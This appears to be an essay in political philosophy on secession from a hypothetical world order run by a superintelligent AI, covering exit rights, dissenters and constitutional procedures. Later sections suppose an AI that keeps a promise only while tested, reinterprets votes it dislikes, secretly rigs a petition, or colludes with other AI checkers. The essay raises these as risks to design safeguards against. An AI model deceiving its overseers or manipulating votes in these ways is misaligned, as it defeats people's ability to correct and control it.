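De Puydt thought governments would improve under panarchy because they would compete for subjects, but a single AI administering every personal code would have no competitors. A personal code may satisfy the resident if she dislikes particular rules, but it won't if she objects to an AI having the final say.

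Allen Buchanan's theory suggests a different reply, that the resident isn't seceding. He treats secession as a group's claim to jurisdiction over territory, meaning the authority to make and enforce rules for everyone there, and she doesn't want to rule anyone. That seems correct, but showing that her claim isn't secession doesn't refute it. She still has an argument for being left alone, though not for keeping the order's police off her street.

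### What the resident could have under one sovereign

She might want to move away, to refuse the order's services, to be free of its laws, or to lose its protection.

Moving away sounds like the most modest of these, and international law already protects it. Under article 12 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a person is free to leave any country, including her own. States may restrict this only for reasons such as national security, public health and the rights of others. But no other state has a matching duty to let her in. Today she can usually find at least one that will. Under a world order, she could move from the city to a mountain and would still be like Hume's passenger, who can't leave the ship. The order could say that it isn't stopping her, but she can't use a right to leave if she has nowhere to go, so the purpose of article 12 supports keeping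 some place outside the order.

She could try to give up her citizenship instead. Under the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness, with narrow exceptions, a person can't lose her nationality by renouncing it unless she has or acquires another. The rule protects people from ending up with no country. If the order were the only state, there would be no other nationality to acquire, so the rule would make her citizenship permanent.

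Refusing services is much easier. Since 1965 the United States has let members of some religious groups, including the Amish, opt out of Social Security. They pay no contributions and receive no benefits, but they still have to obey the law. The order could similarly let the resident refuse its income and advice, and also its medicine unless she had a disease that endangered other people. She couldn't refuse everything, because she would still breathe the air it cleaned and walk on streets it kept safe.

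She could be only partly free from the order's laws. A personal code could release her from rules that mainly concern her own life, but not from rules that protect her neighbours.

Spencer thought that a person who ignores the state exposes himself to "maltreatment" and is free to do so. Hannah Arendt, who was stateless for years after fleeing Nazi Germany, describes in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) how dangerous it can be to live without a state's protection. Human rights supposedly belonged to everybody, but people with no government found that nobody would enforce theirs. She observed that a stateless man could improve his legal position by committing a small burglary, because the courts would then treat him like any other thief. She thought people could become this rightless only once states had organised the whole of humanity, so that a person who lost her place in one political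 community had nowhere else to go. A world order would complete that process, so a person who left it would also have nowhere else to go.

The order shouldn't withdraw the law's protection from anyone, even at her own request. She may choose not to call the police, but robbing her should remain a crime. Nozick's argument supports this, because an order that stops her from enforcing her own rights has to protect them, at least against its own subjects.

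The resident could therefore opt out of most of the order's services and some of its requirements, but not its final authority. She needs another sovereign to escape that authority, so she has reason to hope that the district manages to secede.

### The people who voted to stay

If the district succeeded, it would put many of its people in her position. Of the 60,000 who voted to stay, 20,000 live in the valley, which could remain in the order by its own vote. The other 40,000 would be under a government they had voted against.

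In *Self-Determination, Dissent, and the Problem of Population Transfers*, Lister (2015) complains that philosophers have largely ignored such people. He uses "population transfer" for any significant movement of people who leave because they don't want to be in the new state or the old one. The term covers both forced movements, such as the 1923 exchange between Greece and Turkey, and voluntary ones. Lister argues that even a peaceful secession can wrong the people who opposed it, whereas theorists tend to assume that a just secession would force nobody out and would therefore raise no problem.

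His argument is strongest against choice theories. Losing a vote isn't normally an injustice, but choice theorists can't treat secession as an ordinary vote, because a whole country could then fairly outvote a region that wanted to leave, and the right to secede would disappear. They have to say that keeping people in a state they reject wrongs them, and by the same reasoning, taking the dissenters out of a state they wanted to keep wrongs them too.

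Lister thinks compensation can save the theory, though he is tempted to conclude that it is inconsistent. Dissenters must have full rights in the new state, which must also help any who want to leave for the old one. For instance, it could promise to buy their homes at the pre-split price if nobody else would. The old state must take them back as full members. The expense would also discourage secessionist leaders from drawing a border around valuable land whose residents didn't want to come.

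Who should pay depends on why the secession happened:

| Ground for leaving | Who compensates the dissenters, according to Lister |
|---|---|
| A majority's choice | Mainly the new state |
| Serious injustice | The old state, joined by the new one if it mistreats them |
| Agreement between both sides | Both states |

The district would therefore pay if it left on its vote alone, and the order would pay if the district left because the order had refused it autonomy without good reason. Suppose 10,000 of the 40,000 residents wanted to go, and they owned 5,000 homes worth $200,000 each. Buying the homes would cost $1 billion, or roughly $33,000 for each person who remained, though the district could recover much of that by reselling them. The order could easily afford the same sum.

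Varden's objection to compensation applies here too, however, since paying someone who refused doesn't mean he agreed. A man of 80 who has always lived on the same street may not want to leave it at any price. Panarchy would suit him better, because he could stay at home, keep the order's citizenship and use its clinics, while the district ran the police and the courts.

That arrangement could give the order a pretext for using force in the district. Russia gave passports to many people in the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, then cited the protection of its citizens when it went to war with Georgia in 2008. A treaty should bar the order from using force on behalf of its citizens in the district.

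### Whether a right to leave protects the weak

Some people will also need protection from their own families and communities. A movement that rejects AI may attract groups that reject much else, such as modern medicine or equality for women. Chandran Kukathas argues in "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992) that outsiders should let such groups run their own affairs, even in illiberal ways, provided that members are free to leave. He adds that members are only really free to leave if there is a wider society open to them. The order could be that society for people in the district, but its own subjects would have no wider society to go to.

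Susan Moller Okin replies in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry early and grow up unable to imagine another life. A woman may have no money of her own and may lose everyone she knows if she leaves. She may also want to stay in the group and be treated better.

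Kukathas accepts that a person may lose a great deal by leaving but denies that this makes them unfree to leave. He also worries about giving a central power the authority to reform groups it dislikes. That worry deserves more weight here, because an order with a superintelligent AI could cite the protection of women or children as a reason to take back the whole district.

Okin is more convincing about children, who haven't chosen their group. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Someone brought up that way can leave at eighteen, but she must look for work with only eight years of schooling. Nozick wants communities to be free to live by very different rules, but he still thinks somebody must make sure children know about the alternatives. He sees that this will cause conflict, since a strict community may not want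 its children to hear of a sexually freer one a hundred miles away. The district's own courts and human inspectors should handle such cases, so that protecting children doesn't depend on the order's AI.

### What the district owes them

The district should give equal citizenship to those who voted to stay in the order, and let them keep the order's citizenship too. The offer to buy homes should last for perhaps ten years, because nobody can know on independence day what the new state will be like to live in. Children should get enough schooling to find work on either side of the border, and the same help with moving when they turn eighteen. Teenagers and married women should be able to ask an independent office for help without their families' permission.

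Leaving should also be free of charge. Nozick raises the case of someone whose community paid for his education after he explicitly agreed to use his skills there. Such an agreement might bind an adult who made it freely, but not a child. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants, most of them Jews, large sums for their degrees, and few could pay. A district short of doctors would be tempted to charge them for leaving too.

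The district doesn't owe the dissenters a veto, since that would let 40,000 people keep 180,000 under a government they reject. It also doesn't have to make the dissenters as content as they were before. As Lister says, some of their losses are the ordinary kind that people bear when they lose a vote. For example, the district needn't match the order's medicine, but it mustn't stop anyone from travelling to get it.

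The district should admit people like the city resident when it has room, because it would have justified its own secession by a freedom that she also has. If 10,000 dissenters moved from the district back to the order, people who wanted to leave the order could move into their homes.

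## How a right to leave could be written and judged

The district and the order would probably disagree about whether the district may leave, and somebody would have to settle the dispute. The founders of an AI-governed order could prepare by writing a right to leave into its constitution, though few founders of states have done so. In *Secession*, a brief for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, Ginsburg (2018) counts 15 past and present constitutions, in nine countries, that allow secession, and 60 that fairly explicitly prohibit it. Most constitutions don't mention it. Skoutaris (2024) quotes an old explanation from the jurist Georg Jellinek, that "political suicide is not a legal category". But losing 0.005% of its people would hardly threaten an order's survival.

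### Sunstein's case against writing it down

Sunstein (1991), in *Constitutionalism and Secession*, accepts that secession is often morally justified but argues that constitutions shouldn't include a right to it. He sees a constitution as a precommitment, in which people settle some fundamental questions in advance so that they can govern themselves. A region that may leave whenever it loses a vote has less reason to compromise. It can also threaten to leave unless it gets its way, which gives it something close to a veto. An ordinary dispute over taxes could then threaten the country's survival.

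Supporters of the right reply that it would deter governments from oppressing minorities. Sunstein thinks federalism, civil rights and judicial review usually do this more directly. If they fail, he would rely on a negotiated exit or a right of revolution, which constitutions also leave out. A right of revolution would be worthless to the district, because its people couldn't overthrow a superintelligent AI the way people sometimes overthrow an ordinary government.

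Allen Buchanan replies that Sunstein overlooks how much procedural hurdles could limit use of the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the United States allows constitutional amendments but requires two supermajorities, and that a constitution could restrict secession in the same way. The island of Nevis may leave its federation with St Kitts if two-thirds of its legislature and two-thirds of its voters agree. In 1998 about 62% of voters chose to leave, so the hurdle kept Nevis in the federation even though a majority had voted to leave.

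Wayne Norman goes further and argues that bringing these conflicts under constitutional rules has significant advantages. Some evidence supports him. In *From Catalonia to California*, Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg (2019) found that constitutional ambiguity about secession is associated with more violence and no better chance of success. They also found that a right to secede is associated with a higher chance of break-up, as Sunstein might expect. But few constitutions grant the right, and the countries that grant it may have been more divided to begin with.

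Shorten (2014), in *Constitutional secession rights, exit threats and multinational democracy*, takes a middle position. He thinks a region can rarely carry out a cynical threat to leave, and that a well-designed clause can prevent the most exploitative threats. But he concedes that the right makes threats easier and may give some regions unfair power.

Buchanan also argues that groups may refuse to join a new union unless they can later leave. In Burma, minority peoples insisted on a right to leave before independence. The 1947 constitution gave some states a right to secede, which they could not use for the first ten years. The army seized power in 1962, and the 2008 constitution forbids any part of the country to "ever secede". A promised right to leave may persuade groups to join, then be taken away after they have joined.

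### Whether a threat to leave would work on an AI

Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, use a mathematical model to show how an exit right can protect a weaker member. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states produce 100 units a year each on their own and 240 in total together. Each year, one state holds power and proposes how to divide the 240. The other can accept or cause a deadlock that leaves each with only 80.

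Without an exit right, whichever state holds power keeps 160 and offers 80 to the other. The weaker state gains from joining only if it expects to hold power at least a quarter of the time. If it can leave for a one-off loss of 5, the stronger state has to make better offers to keep it, and the weaker state gains from joining if it expects to hold power about 8% of the time.

The district would almost never hold power in the order. In the model, a state with no prospect of power wouldn't join even with an exit right. But the right would still help such a state a great deal if it were already inside, because the ruler could take only as much as the cost of leaving, which is 5 units in all, instead of 20 every year.

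This protection works because the stronger state wants the extra output that the union produces. An order whose machines do nearly all the work would lose almost nothing if 400,000 people left. A threat to leave would then have little force, which mostly removes Sunstein's worry about blackmail. But the right would also do little to deter abuse, and its remaining value would be as a way out.

Sunstein's argument would regain some force if an elected legislature made the order's laws. Human legislators might want the district's metal, or fear that other districts would leave too, and would make concessions to keep the district. A right to leave could also harm politics inside the district, whoever ruled the order, because local leaders might spend decades campaigning for independence instead of improving the schools.

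The order could also threaten to expel the residents, who would then lose its medicine. A sovereign can expel a territory against its wishes, as Malaysia did with Singapore in 1965. A right to leave should therefore come with a right not to be expelled.

### Ethiopia, Canada and the European Union

Three existing procedures show what founders would have to decide.

| | Ethiopia, article 39 | Canada, 1998 ruling and Clarity Act | European Union, article 50 |
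|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start | A "Nation, Nationality and People" | A province | A member state |
| First step | Two-thirds of the group's legislature votes to leave | The House of Commons decides whether the referendum question is clear | The state decides under its own constitution and notifies the European Council |
| Popular vote | The federal government holds a referendum within three years, and a simple majority wins | The House of Commons decides afterwards whether the majority was clear | Left to the state |
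| Terms | The government transfers its powers, and the two sides divide assets as a law prescribes | The parties negotiate a constitutional amendment | The two sides negotiate a withdrawal agreement |
| If talks fail | No rule | No rule | The state leaves after two years, unless it and all the other members agree to extend |

Article 39 of Ethiopia's constitution calls the right to secede "unconditional", so a group needs no grievance. Only the vote in the legislature needs a supermajority, although the encyclopedia describes the procedure as requiring two. The federal government has to hold the referendum, so the party opposing secession runs the vote. The group also has to share things like customs, language and identity, which people united only by their rejection of AI might not. No group has left under article 39, and the article didn't prevent a war between the federal government and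 the Tigray region from 2020 to 2022.

In the Quebec case, the Canadian Supreme Court held that the province couldn't leave unilaterally, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. The court left politicians to decide what counts as clear. In the Clarity Act of 2000, the federal Parliament gave that decision to its lower house without naming a percentage. Quebec's legislature responded with a law setting the threshold at half the valid votes plus one. If talks broke down, the court expected other countries to consider how each side had behaved when deciding whether to recognise Quebec, but a world order would have no outside countries to make this judgment.

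Article 50 is the only one of these procedures that specifies what happens if the two sides can't agree. The member leaves when the deadline passes, unless it is extended. The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions. The deadline prevents the union from keeping a member by stalling, but it puts pressure on whichever side would suffer more without an agreement. In the district's case, the pressure would fall on the side that needs the medicine. Article 50 doesn't specify what happens to regions that disagree with the decision to leave. Scotland and Northern Ireland voted to remain, but neither could use Article 50 to stay.

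A district isn't a member state, either. In *A multilevel theory of democratic secession*, Bauböck (2019) argues that only a member state of a union has a unilateral right to leave, and even then it must negotiate fair terms. A restored version of the old state would fit that description better than the district. Leventoglu and colleagues cite a finding that 60% of 142 sampled international agreements had an exit clause. They suggest that such clauses are credible because forcing a sovereign state to stay is usually very difficult. The order would have very little difficulty keeping the district.

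### Judging a claim without outsiders

Bossacoma Busquets (2019), in *Morality and Legality of Secession*, argues that a legal right, unlike a moral one, needs institutions to recognise it, judge disputes about it and enforce it. Seceding groups today can sometimes rely on institutions outside the state they are leaving. After Kosovo declared independence in 2008, many countries recognised it, and the International Court of Justice later advised that the declaration hadn't broken international law. The district would have no outside court to hear its case, no other country to recognise it and no power able to enforce a judgment against the order.

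A tribunal of human judges could replace the foreign court. The order shouldn't be able to appoint, dismiss or reward them, so the two sides could each choose half from a list of experienced judges. But a ruling does little if the losing party can ignore it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and owed it compensation. The United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. Governments more often obey their own courts, partly because officials and soldiers might refuse to serve a government that didn't. An order with automated police wouldn't face that risk.

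Developers could try to build a commitment into the AI itself to let people secede. If this worked, nobody would have to enforce the right, because the AI is the only party strong enough to violate it. But somebody has to control the AI's instructions. If that were the project's board, as in Forethought's scenario, the board could delete the commitment after receiving a petition. The founders could require five years' notice of any change and exempt petitions already under way from it. An AI committed to respecting "valid" votes could also find something invalid about every vote it disliked, so it would be safer to commit it to obeying the tribunal's rulings. People could test the commitment by letting a small place leave early on, while they could still switch the AI off. However, an AI that meant to break its promise later would have good reason to keep it during the test.

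Several AI systems, built by different groups, could also check the order's evidence for the judges. Suppose each of three systems misses a false claim 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If half of each system's mistakes come from a flaw they all share, such as the same misleading training data, all three miss it about 5% of the time. The systems could also help with enforcement if each controlled part of the order's police. *Constitutional secession clauses* (Chen and Ordeshook, 1994) describes a game with two stable outcomes. In one, a disadvantaged member secedes and the others don't punish it. In the other, it stays because they would. A constitution can determine which outcome occurs by setting the members' expectations of one another. Similarly, a clause could lead each AI system to expect that the others won't help retake a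 district that left lawfully. This wouldn't protect the district if the systems colluded or if one controlled the rest.

Founders who can't solve these problems could adopt an interim constitution with a fixed date for renegotiation, as Forethought suggests. Its precedent is Intelsat, whose members agreed interim terms in 1964 and brought permanent ones into force in 1973. But the United States, which dominated Intelsat at first, needed other countries to build ground stations and carry calls. An order that didn't need anyone's cooperation could let the talks fail and continue under the old terms. To prevent this, the constitution would have to end the order's powers over a country if the two sides hadn't agreed by the deadline, and the AI would have to accept this. The deadline should also come early, while people can still make the AI comply.

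### A model procedure

The procedure proposed below for an AI-governed order combines parts of these models, though none of them was written for that purpose. It assumes a human tribunal and an AI that obeys its rulings.

| Step | What has to happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | 10% of the adults in a continuous area sign | 6 months |
| Autonomy talks | The residents propose self-government within the order, and the order replies | 12 months |
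| Hearing | The tribunal rules on the boundary, viability, danger to outsiders and any injustice | 6 months |
| First vote | Most voters, including at least 40% of all adults, choose to leave | 3 months |
| Negotiation | The two sides settle land, money, medicine and inspections | 24 months |
| Second vote | The same majority accepts the terms | 3 months |
| Handover | The new state makes its own laws at once and takes over services in stages | 10 years at most |

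Independence would therefore come up to four and a half years after the petition began. If the two sides couldn't agree on an item, the tribunal would have to choose one side's final offer unchanged, as arbitrators do in American baseball salary disputes. This would discourage extreme demands, since the tribunal would probably pick the other side's offer. If the order refused to take part, the tribunal would adopt the district's offer. The second vote would let people judge the actual terms. Liechtenstein, which allows its communes to secede, also holds a second vote after negotiations if a treaty is to govern the exit.

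Bossacoma Busquets sets seven conditions for secession, including negotiation, viability with compensation, protection of minorities and no serious harm to third parties. This procedure includes most of them, but not his requirement that the group be a nation. He would also relax the conditions for people whom the state has treated unjustly. The tribunal could do the same by letting victims of serious abuse skip the autonomy talks.

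The district would need 30,000 signatures and would then have to ask for autonomy, which it has never done. If the order gave it secure control of its clinics and schools, many residents might settle for that. If not, the tribunal would ask the old state's other 9.6 million people whether they wanted that state back or would release the district. It would also examine the danger of secession. If inspections could keep the danger low, the vote would be enough. Otherwise the district would need to prove a serious injustice. If the danger were extreme, the tribunal could refuse, but it would have to set a date to reconsider.

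The district's 180,000 votes to leave would easily pass the first ballot. If the valley voted separately to stay, the second ballot would cover the 270,000 adults outside it. In the referendum, 175,000 of them voted to leave and 40,000 to stay. With the same turnout, the leave side would need 108,000 votes, which is 40% of those adults. The order would therefore win if slightly more than 67,000 leave voters, or 38% of them, switched to stay. Its AI might be persuasive enough to change that many minds, so the AI should have to stop campaigning well before each vote.

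The order could also abuse the procedure by overwhelming the judges with millions of pages of evidence, so they should be able to limit its length and disregard anything that independent experts can't check. It could move loyal people into the district after the petition, so the voters' roll should close on the day the petition begins. It could offer medicine on terms that it could change after independence. Tushnet (2025) points out in *E Uno Plures* that existing treaties provide "off-the-shelf" models for agreements between separating countries, and using their standard terms would leave less room for hidden traps.

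Secessionist leaders could draw the boundary to suit themselves, so the tribunal rules on it before anyone votes. They could also build a forbidden AI during the years of talks, so inspections should begin when they file the petition. They could keep filing petitions to extract concessions, as Sunstein would expect, but a ten-year wait after a failed vote would stop most of that.

But the order could also exploit the waiting period. Its AI could secretly organise a petition before the secessionists were ready, make sure they lost the vote, and so block another one for ten years. To prevent this, the tribunal should allow an earlier vote if 25% of adults, or 75,000 people in the district, sign a new petition.
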